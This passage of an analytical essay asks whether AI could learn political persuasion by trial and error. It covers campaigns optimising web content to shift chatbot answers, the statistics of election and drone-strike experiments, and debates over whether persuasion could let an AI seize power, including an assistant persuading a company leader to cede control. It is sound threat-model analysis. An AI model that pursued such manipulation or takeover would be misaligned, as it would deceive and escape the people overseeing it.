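A campaign could keep training the simulator on its latest surveys, as Kolluri and colleagues did with old experiments. That should help with recent events if the surveys include the kinds of messages the campaign is considering. If a model is learning to exploit the simulator, the most useful surveys would test the messages that the simulator rates highest, because mistakes there do the most damage.

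Another option is to leave the simulator as it is and correct its answers statistically. van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, regard simulated respondents as too unreliable to replace people and instead use their answers to make experiments on people more precise. In the simplest version, a researcher tests a message on many simulated voters and a smaller number of real ones, and also simulates each of the real ones. The estimate is then

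corrected effect = simulated effect + (real effect − simulated effect for the same people)

If the simulator predicts a gain of 3 points for everyone and 2.8 points for the people surveyed, but their real gain was 1 point, the corrected estimate is 3 + (1 − 2.8), or 1.2 points. The term in brackets measures the simulator's error for the people surveyed.

This removes the simulator's bias however bad it is, but the campaign still has to survey people about every message, and it may need almost as many respondents as before. If the simulated answers explain a fifth of the variation left after accounting for party and other background data, 4,000 respondents give the same precision as 5,000 would without the simulator. A simulator whose answers mostly reflect a person's party adds very little, because the campaign can get the same information by asking which party the person supports.

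To get unlimited cheap trials, the campaign would have to measure the simulator's errors on some messages and assume they were similar for the rest. That may work for small variations on a tested advertisement, but it is much riskier for a new kind of message. Hullman, Broska and colleagues say in *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) that researchers have little guidance on when simulations support valid conclusions about people.

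### Campaigning to chatbots

Some campaigns now write for chatbots as well as for voters. The National Conference on Citizenship estimates that about 25% of eligible American voters have asked a chatbot about a candidate when deciding how to vote (Reuters, *US political candidates tailor messages for AI models used by voters*, October 2026). Campaigns have therefore begun to change what they put online and then check how chatbots describe their candidates. Consultants call this generative engine optimisation, after search engine optimisation, the older practice of trying to rank highly in search results.

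Reuters obtained a plan that Visigent, a Texas firm, wrote for Mike Minogue, the Republican candidate for governor of Massachusetts. It proposed publishing hundreds of policy pages, buying placements on websites that chatbots already cite, and posting on Reddit and YouTube. The firm would track the main chatbots' answers and keep changing the content until the answers reflected Minogue's platform. Minogue's campaign did not respond to Reuters, so it isn't clear how much of the plan it carried out.

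In a simpler case, a candidate for the board of the Denver area's regional transit district used CampSight, a tool that shows candidates what chatbots say about them. Run for Something, a group that helps progressives seek office, built the tool. Chatbots often told voters that the position wasn't a real elected office. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) reports that the candidate arranged profiles for himself and his opponents on Ballotpedia, an election reference website, so that the site would list the race.

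Changing a chatbot's answers is much closer to chess than persuading voters is, because staff can ask it the same question hundreds of times in an afternoon and directly measure the answers they want to change. If a chatbot recommends a candidate in 30% of its answers, detecting a rise to 40% takes about 360 questions before the change and 360 after it. El and Zou make a similar point about AI shopping assistants: a seller who trains on simulated customers faces a much smaller mismatch if the real customers are also language models.

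But comparing answers before and after a change is not a randomised experiment. The company behind the chatbot may have updated it in the meantime, or a newspaper may have published a profile of the candidate. A campaign could deal with this by rewriting its pages on a random half of the issues and comparing how the chatbot's answers changed on the two halves.

Without such tests, consultants can rely on the wrong measure. Campaigns & Elections' *The ‘Do My Own Research’ Voter Has a New Research Assistant* describes a consultant's attempt to score campaign websites on how well AI search tools could use them. In the 2025 race for governor of New Jersey, the Republican Jack Ciattarelli's site scored 74, one of the highest marks. But when the testers asked Google's AI what he would do about healthcare, it cited none of his pages. Its sources included two organisations that had endorsed his opponent,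 Mikie Sherrill, whose site scored 66.

A better answer from a chatbot does not necessarily win votes, either. Tom Steyer spent more than $200 million of his own money in California's 2026 primary for governor and came third. NOTUS, an American news organisation, reports that Run for Something partly blames chatbots for this result because they ranked him sixth on issues such as the cost of living. But the chatbots may have ranked him low for the same reasons that voters did. Testing whether their answers reduced his support would have required showing different answers to randomly chosen voters and asking how they planned to vote.

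## Is political influence easier to learn by trial than war?

A fair comparison of war and persuasion would match wars with elections, and drone strikes with single messages. The idea that war offers too few cases to learn from, while persuasion offers millions of trials, comes from counting whole wars but single messages.

### Counting at the same level

The Correlates of War Project's list of wars, which scholars often use, contains 95 wars between states from 1816 to 2007, or about one every two years. The National Elections Database contains 6,309 presidential and parliamentary elections from 1789 to 2023, or about 27 a year.

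Both totals depend on definitions. Gleditsch (2004), in *A Revised List of Wars Between and Within Independent States, 1816-2002*, found additional wars after revising the list of independent states. The Correlates of War Project's *COW War Data, 1816* also separately lists wars within states and wars between non-state groups. *Democratic Electoral Systems, 1919-2020* covers only elections that count as democratic under at least one of five measures. It includes 1,826 lower-house elections and 648 first rounds of presidential elections, a combined total of about 24 a year. Even by this stricter count, national elections are about fifty times as frequent as wars between states.

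| | Number of cases | Delay before the result | Clarity of the result | Cost of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political message | Over 3 million texts from one firm | Seconds for a click, months for a vote | Clear for a click, very faint for a vote | A few cents, perhaps an annoyed voter |
| Drone strike | Unknown, but one archive holds 2 million hours of drone video | Seconds or minutes | Often visible on camera | A drone, sometimes its crew |
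| Network intrusion | Unknown, since many go unnoticed | Seconds to months | Usually clear to the attacker | The defender may notice and close the gap |
| National election | 6,309 in 235 years | Months to a year or more | Officials count the votes | Usually a few years out of office |
| War between states | 95 in 192 years | Days to years | Scholars often disagree | Many deaths, lost territory, sometimes the state itself |
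| Regime or alliance changed by bargaining | Few in any one country | Weeks to years | The change is clear, but its cause is not | A lost partner, or prison if the plan was secret |
| Regime or alliance changed by force | Few in any one country | Hours to years | The change is clear, but its cause is not | Prison, death or civil war |

Elections are much easier to learn from than wars. A party that loses can usually try again in a few years under similar rules, but a country can't keep losing wars until it learns how to win one. The results of wars are also less certain. *A Revised Look at Interstate Wars, 1816–2007* (Stam, Reiter and Horowitz, 2014) checked 95 wars and concluded that more than 30% needed a correction on a basic point, such as whether the war took place, who fought in it, who started it or how it ended.

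National elections are much more frequent than wars, but learning from them by trial would still take a long time. It takes about 559 evenly matched races to distinguish a strategist who wins 55% of them from one who wins half by chance. A consulting firm that worked for one side in every national election in the democracies would reach that number in about 23 years. At the historical rate, it would take more than 1,100 years for that many wars between states to occur.

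Copies of an AI system could work on more elections than any firm does. They would still have to work out which lessons carry over from one country to another. Canvassing, for example, seems to raise turnout much less in Europe than in the United States.

### Two million hours of drone video

War offers far more practice than the count of 95 suggests if single actions are counted. OCHI, a non-profit Ukrainian system, collects video from more than 15,000 drone crews. Its founder said it had gathered two million hours, or 228 years, of battlefield footage since 2022 (RNZ, 2024). In March 2026 Ukraine opened an online portal that gives allied governments and defence companies more than two million hours of combat footage. The archive grows by over five terabytes a day, according to DW. The American company Enabled Intelligence offers another collection of half a million hours, according to RBC-Ukraine's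 *Ukraine gives allies thousands of hours of battlefield footage* (2026).

An hour of drone video may contain few trials, because the drone may spend most of that time over empty fields. But attacks can make very good trials, because their effects are large and easy to see. Suppose a new way of approaching a target raises the share of drones that hit it from 30% to 40%. By the sample-size formula for the letter experiment, detecting this takes about 360 flights with each method. If a tenth of OCHI's 15,000 crews made one attack each, they could finish the test in a day. Detecting that a message raises a candidate's support from 50% to 51% takes 39,200 people in each group, all of whom must say how they intend to vote.

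An army can therefore learn to hit a tank much faster than a campaign can learn to win a vote. However, a fair test of two methods would have to assign them to crews at random, and an archive shows only what crews chose to do. Random assignment matters less for teaching a computer to recognise a tank, because a person can check the answer in the picture. RNZ reports that both sides in Ukraine already use AI to scan images for targets far faster than people can.

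All this footage also comes from one war. The crews share an enemy, a landscape and a set of weapons, just as everyone in a campaign's experiment shares an election. More flights will show more precisely what works against the Russian army this year, but not how much of that would work against another army. The enemy also has a strong reason to find a defence against whatever is destroying its tanks. Some voters learn to ignore campaign texts, but few put sustained effort into resisting them.

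Destroying tanks is also a proxy measure, like clicks, because an army can hit more targets every month and still lose the war.

Network intrusions share some of the advantages of drone strikes for learning by trial and error. An attacker often finds out at once whether a stolen password works, and can rehearse an attack on a private copy of the same software. A campaign can rehearse only on simulated voters, which are much less accurate copies. But one failed intrusion can alert the defender, who may then fix the weakness permanently.

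### Persuading a minister or a general

Most trials in politics involve large numbers of voters, donors or customers, but much political power depends on a few people who know one another and on decisions they make only once.

When no party wins a majority in an election, for example, party leaders have to agree on a coalition. Democracies held 1,826 lower-house elections between 1919 and 2020, so at most that many rounds of coalition talks directly followed an election in that period. Although everyone can see which parties formed the government, hardly anyone learns which offer or argument brought them together. A negotiator can't make a different offer to a random half of the other parties and compare the results, because there may be only two of them and they talk to each other.

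It is even harder to practise persuading a minister or a general, because a minister who rejects a proposal will remember it the next time, and a general who refuses to join a coup may report the plot.

The staff of a movement with a million members can learn by trial which emails bring people to meetings or persuade them to renew their membership. But two leaders may quarrel only once, so the staff can't use trial and error to learn how to stop them from splitting the movement.

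Seizing office usually takes a long series of such steps, and a single failure may end the attempt. This is a known problem in reinforcement learning. If every step has a probability q of leading to a dead end, the chance of completing H steps is

(1 − q)^H

If each step has a 10% risk of failure, a plan with 20 steps succeeds about 12% of the time and a plan with 40 steps about 1.5% of the time. A system rewarded only for completing the plan will therefore rarely get a reward. Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, add that a chess program can return to an earlier position and try another move, which nobody can do in the real world. For example, a plotter betrayed by an ally can't return to the point before the betrayal and try something else.

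A learner could instead practise the steps one at a time. One step, getting a meeting with an official, can be studied in a proper experiment.

### Donors and constituents

Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, tested whether people get better access to members of Congress if the office knows they donate to campaigns. They worked with CREDO Action, a liberal organisation that wanted support for a bill to ban a chemical. The experiment covered all 191 House members from one party who had not yet sponsored the bill.

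In each district, CREDO Action found about a dozen of its members who had donated to political campaigns and were willing to attend a meeting. Kalla and Broockman sorted the offices into groups of three with similar politicians, then randomly chose one office in each group to receive an email requesting a meeting with "local campaign donors". The other two offices received emails in which the same kind of people were called "local constituents". Nobody claimed that the visitors had donated to the politician they were asking to meet. Offices that didn't answer got one reminder.

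| Most senior person offered | Constituents (127 offices) | Donors (64 offices) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% | 0.07 |
| Chief of staff or above | 2.4% | 12.5% | 0.006 |
| Legislative director, deputy chief of staff or above | 5.5% | 18.8% | 0.005 |
| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% | 0.26 |

Mentioning donations did not clearly raise the chance of getting a meeting, but it raised the chance of meeting someone important. (The article's text gives 56.7% and 51.6% as the shares of offices that agreed to any meeting, but its results table shows that these are the shares that did not.)

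The percentages for the chief of staff or above come from eight offices out of 64 and three out of 127. These counts are enough to show that donors had an advantage, but too small to establish whether it was twofold or tenfold.

Access isn't the same as influence. *Campaign Contributions and Access to Congressional Offices*, a study of lobbying for foreign clients, describes access as having little value in itself but making it possible to influence what officials do. Kalla and Broockman also counted how many politicians later sponsored the bill. Only nine did, in equal proportions in the two groups, and some of their offices had never answered the emails. With so few cases, the experiment provides very little evidence about whether the meetings changed anybody's position.

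Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez later ran an experiment on local government, reported in *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?* They sent public records requests to municipalities in five American states and found no evidence that donors had greater access. This doesn't contradict the result from Congress, because the law obliges a city to deal with a records request, whereas politicians can choose whom to meet.

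The small number of members of Congress limits how much anyone can learn by experimenting on them. If a researcher divided all 435 House members into two equal groups, and about half of them would otherwise support a bill, the experiment could reliably detect only an effect of about 13 percentage points or more. Using their past votes to predict their positions would help considerably, but the researcher could not add more representatives the way a survey company can recruit more respondents. The offices would also begin to notice if researchers kept sending them test emails.

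### Could persuasion bring power quickly?

People who disagree about whether AI could gain power through persuasion often have different kinds of persuasion in mind. Barak and Edelman report that the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists "social manipulation" among the abilities an advanced AI might develop, along with hacking, strategy and technological research. Social manipulation could mean swaying millions of voters or a handful of officials.

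In *Persuasion Tools*, Kokotajlo (2020) mostly considers the persuasion of large audiences. He imagines chatbots, news feeds and other systems that learn from the reactions of whole populations. Past propagandists learned from slower and noisier signals, if they learned at all. Some persuasive strategies may work only on certain people and only after a lot of refinement, and Kokotajlo thinks AI will have enough data to find them.

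He labels the essay as speculation. He expects AI to become more persuasive gradually, rather than suddenly being able to convince anyone of anything, and thinks people's defences will improve too. But he argues that small improvements in persuasion could still matter a great deal, for example if they made an idea spread 10% faster. If each person who hears an idea passes it on to 1.1 others instead of one, the tenth round of sharing reaches about 2.6 times as many people.

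The experiments since 2020 partly support him. A reward model trained on tens of thousands of conversations made other models more persuasive, although the gain was small for the best ones. He was also right that machines would get far more feedback than propagandists ever had. But most of that feedback is clicks, replies and opinions expressed a few minutes after a conversation. In the study of expert persuaders, most of AI's effect on opinions had disappeared 5 to 10 months later. A system can therefore learn very little from such feedback about what people will believe at the next election, even if it collects it constantly from the whole population.

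Kokotajlo also imagines a "coach" that listens to a conversation and advises one person on how to persuade another. He suggests that a coach would be a big deal if it made requests 30% more likely to succeed. The benefit would be even greater for a plan with many steps. Suppose a politician needs the support of 20 people in turn, each of whom has a 70% chance of agreeing. All 20 will agree about once in 1,250 attempts. If a coach raises each person's chance by 30%, to 91%, all 20 will agree about once in seven attempts.

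Because the chances of success at each step multiply, long plans are hard to learn from, but any improvement in the individual steps is very valuable. The coach could learn those steps from millions of ordinary conversations with salespeople, colleagues and strangers. Nobody knows how much that skill would help with a general who is deciding whether to commit treason, and researchers have no ethical way to find out.

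*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that far subtler routes to power become possible if AI becomes persuasive enough to influence the head of an AI company. The argument depends entirely on a few such people, who may be unusually easy to persuade because they tend to expect AI to turn out well and to think highly of what they have built.

Evidence about voters can't show whether an AI assistant could persuade a company's leader to hand over control. An assistant she uses every day would have one advantage over a campaign, since it could learn from thousands of small exchanges with her which suggestions she accepts. But accepting advice about a meeting is very different from handing over control of the company, and the assistant would have no earlier handovers to learn from. She also has colleagues, a board and possibly other AI systems to consult.

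### Limits on persuasion and on planning

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are much more sceptical. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they treat AI as a tool that people can keep under control, and compare it with electricity and the internet. In a passage that a reader quotes on their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, they predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act "against their own self-interest". They argue that chance limits how well anyone can do at many tasks, and that people are already close to the limit.

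*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, argues that an apparent limit set by chance may only be a limit on human ability. Its example is predicting protein shapes, where it puts human accuracy at about 40% and that of the AI system AlphaFold at about 90%. It says the predictions about forecasting and persuasion are already false or soon will be.

The 2026 experiments weaken the argument about limits, at least for conversations in writing. AI changed opinions by about 50% more than elite debaters did, so the debaters can't have been close to the most that anyone could achieve. The experiments are weaker evidence against the prediction itself, because people who change their minds about a policy aren't acting against their own interests. In the closest test, AI raised more than three times as much for Save the Children as professional canvassers did, but giving up a few pence of a bonus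 is a very mild sacrifice. The researchers also didn't test teams of people using simple tools. AI's lead disappeared when it had to write as slowly and briefly as the coached debaters, although a real system would not have to.

This prediction could be about millions of strangers or a single official. The studies so far provide much more evidence about strangers, who had little at stake and no adviser to warn them, than about officials.

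Barak and Edelman's main argument is about long plans, so it bears most directly on attempts to win and keep power. They accept that AI could overtake people at hacking, marketing and other tasks whose results people can judge quickly. But they think superior intelligence helps less the further ahead a plan reaches. Advanced weather models, for example, are much better than simple rules a few days ahead, but lose most of that advantage after a few weeks. Politics involves many people who are hard to predict, so the best planners may lose most of their advantage fairly early in a long plan.

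Barak and Edelman also cite army entrance tests of Swedish men. Those who later became members of parliament scored about 0.7 standard deviations above the average, mayors about 0.6, and doctors 1.2. They infer that jobs with long-term responsibilities depend less on the kind of ability in which AI is likely to excel.

This evidence is weak. Parties and voters choose politicians for many reasons, including local ties and loyalty, and may not choose the people who would be best at the job. Even if greater intelligence adds little to a politician's career, an AI able to hold a million conversations at once might still gain a lot from them.

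Barak and Edelman say they are sceptical about social manipulation. They write that anyone who has tried to talk a dog out of a bone or a child out of a toy has seen how little an advantage in intelligence can help. AI has since considerably changed the opinions of adults discussing public policy, so the comparison now looks less convincing for them, though it may still apply to a president who doesn't want to leave office.

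The persuasion experiments don't refute their argument about planning, however. A nine-minute conversation is the sort of short task they expect AI to do well. They also expect people to use AI for such tasks, so they consider the relevant contest to be between an AI with a long-term plan and people who have their own AI tools.

### When rivals test too

An advantage in persuasion matters less if the other side has it too. In the earlier example, a campaign with $5 million gains about 9,000 votes by testing ten advertisements. If its opponent has the same budget and runs the same kind of test, both gain about 9,000 votes and the margin doesn't change. If either side then stopped testing, it would lose about 9,000 votes relative to the other.

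This result depends on the two sides having similar budgets. A campaign with $1 million gains only about 400 votes from the same test, so when both campaigns run it, the richer one's lead grows by about 8,600 votes.

An advantage in data alone may matter less. Suppose one campaign tests each of its ten advertisements on 4,000 people and its rival tests each of its ten on 20,000, both with good background data. By the earlier formula, the first gains about 0.36 percentage points from choosing well and the second about 0.47. Perfect knowledge would bring only 0.52 points, so the rival can't get much further ahead by buying more data. A better idea, such as the Michigan letter about the neighbours, could put it further ahead, but an opponent can copy a letter or an advertisement as soon as someone passes it on.

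Kokotajlo says that if every ideology got equally powerful persuasion tools, the balance among them might not change. But he expects the tools to spread unevenly, partly because larger movements have more money and data, and partly because the tools get better with use. He thinks this will probably lead fairly quickly to a world with fewer and stronger ideologies. Barak and Edelman instead expect a world where every side has advanced technology and no single system dominates. Who is right depends largely on how long a leader can stay ahead.

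A better chatbot would probably not be decisive on its own. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive on a 100-point scale than the August 2024 version. Suppose two opposing campaigns texted the same voters, one using the newer version and the other using the older one. If 1.2% of the voters replied, as happened with Vector Political's texts, the newer version's advantage would average only about 0.04 points across everyone texted. A much better model, or one that people talked to for other reasons, could have a far larger effect.

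The timing of an advantage also matters, because opinions drift back after a conversation. A campaign that is ahead in March may have lost its lead by November, while one that is ahead in the last week could win. After an ordinary election, the loser has several years to catch up, and many other parties and organisations may be trying to do the same. A temporary lead becomes much more dangerous if the winner can use office to control the media or change how elections work.

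A company that controls the channel can also stop its rivals from catching up. A social media platform can show one side's messages more often, refuse the other side's advertisements, or prevent it from running tests. The platform can also run much larger trials than anybody else. A trial needs nearly 8 million people to detect a change of 0.1 percentage points in turnout, which is too many for almost any campaign, but Facebook's 2010 experiment involved 61 million.

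The best available clue to what one-sided control of advertising could achieve comes from an experiment in which Meta removed political advertisements from some users' feeds before the 2020 election. Allcott and colleagues estimated that a party's own advertisements on Facebook gained it about 2.0 net votes per 100 of its supporters who used the platform. Suppose a platform removed only one party's advertisements, 48% of voters supported that party, and half of those supporters used the platform. The party's margin would fall by about 0.5 percentage points, compared with the 0.6 points by which Biden won Wisconsin in 2020. The interval around the estimate runs from a slight gain for the party to a loss of about one point.

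A platform's owner could also change which news stories or chatbot answers people see, though the experiment did not test this. The owner could measure the effect on turnout by using the voter register to compare how many people voted in random groups of users. Outsiders would see only what appeared on their own screens, and might not know a trial had taken place.
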